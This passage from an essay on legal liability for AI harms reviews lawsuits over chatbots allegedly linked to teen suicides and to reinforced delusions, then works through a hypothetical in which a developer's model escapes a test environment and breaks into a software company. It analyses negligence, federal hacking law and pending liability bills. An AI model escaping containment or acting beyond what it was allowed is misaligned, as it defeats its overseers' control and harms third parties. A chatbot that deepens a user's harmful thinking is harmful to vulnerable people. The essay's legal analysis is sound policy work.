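In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Cynthia Montoya of Colorado brought one of the other cases. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Montoya's daughter Juliana began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. McQue also reports that technology companies are trying to write state chatbot laws that exempt some of their key products.

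OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued in August 2025 for negligence and defective design. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. In December 2025 the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her. This suit is closer than the others to a case about terrorism or hacking because the victim was not the chatbot's user.

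The suits help future plaintiffs because other judges can adopt the Florida court's reasoning about products, although it does not bind them. Lawyers can also demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which may reveal more about a company's safety decisions than the reports that state laws require.

Lawsuits over catastrophic harm would be harder to win than the chatbot suits. In the chatbot suits, the conversations link the product directly to the person who died, and the families can point to feasible precautions, such as ending a dangerous conversation or alerting a parent. A victim of a biological attack would have to trace the weapon to a particular model and show that the model's help made a difference. If the model had behaved in a way nobody knew how to prevent, the victim might have no safer design to point to. OpenAI can afford to compensate a hundred families,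 but it could not afford to compensate the victims of a pandemic, even if they won.

### What a hacked company could claim

Suppose another firm's model escapes from a test and breaks into a software company in California. The model copies some internal data but destroys nothing, and nobody is hurt. The company spends $3 million on investigators, new credentials and warnings to customers.

The victim's best claim is probably negligence. The developer ran a dangerous test in an environment that failed to contain it, and better isolation was available. The developer could not argue that the AI had acted autonomously, because California has barred that defense since January 2026. It could still dispute whether it should have foreseen the attack.

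The type of loss is a harder problem, because courts often refuse compensation for negligence that costs someone money without injuring them or damaging their property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that had lost income because of a nearby gas leak. The hacked company has a stronger argument than those businesses did, since the model entered the company's own systems. The company could also claim property damage if the model had deleted or corrupted files, but it might lose if the model only copied them.

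The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of responding to an attack. But it mostly covers people who gain access intentionally, and it excludes claims for negligently designed software. The developer told its model to hack, but not to hack this company. The developer's position would be much worse if its staff had noticed the attack and let it continue.

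Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities generally requires physical harm. Product liability is also a poor fit, especially for a research prototype the developer never sold. The AI LEAD Act would not help, because it judges defects at the time of "sale or distribution" and does not list companies among those who can sue. That omission may be a mistake, since the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". The EU directive deliberately excludes companies.

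Two newer proposals come closer. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Hawley had argued for such a law at a Senate hearing the day before, putting him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

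Under Weil's approach, the company could recover more than its costs. If a jury found that the test had carried a 0.01% chance of a $100 billion disaster, the jury could add $10 million in punitive damages to the $3 million. To get punitive damages under current law, the company would have to prove malice or recklessness, which might be possible if the developer had ignored earlier escapes.

Congress or a state could solve the basic problem with a much simpler rule. If a developer's model enters someone's computer system without permission during a test, the developer would pay the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion, even if the developer was not careless. Courts could calculate that cost from invoices, and insurers could probably price the risk. Attacks ordered by a customer need a separate rule, because the customer should normally pay first.
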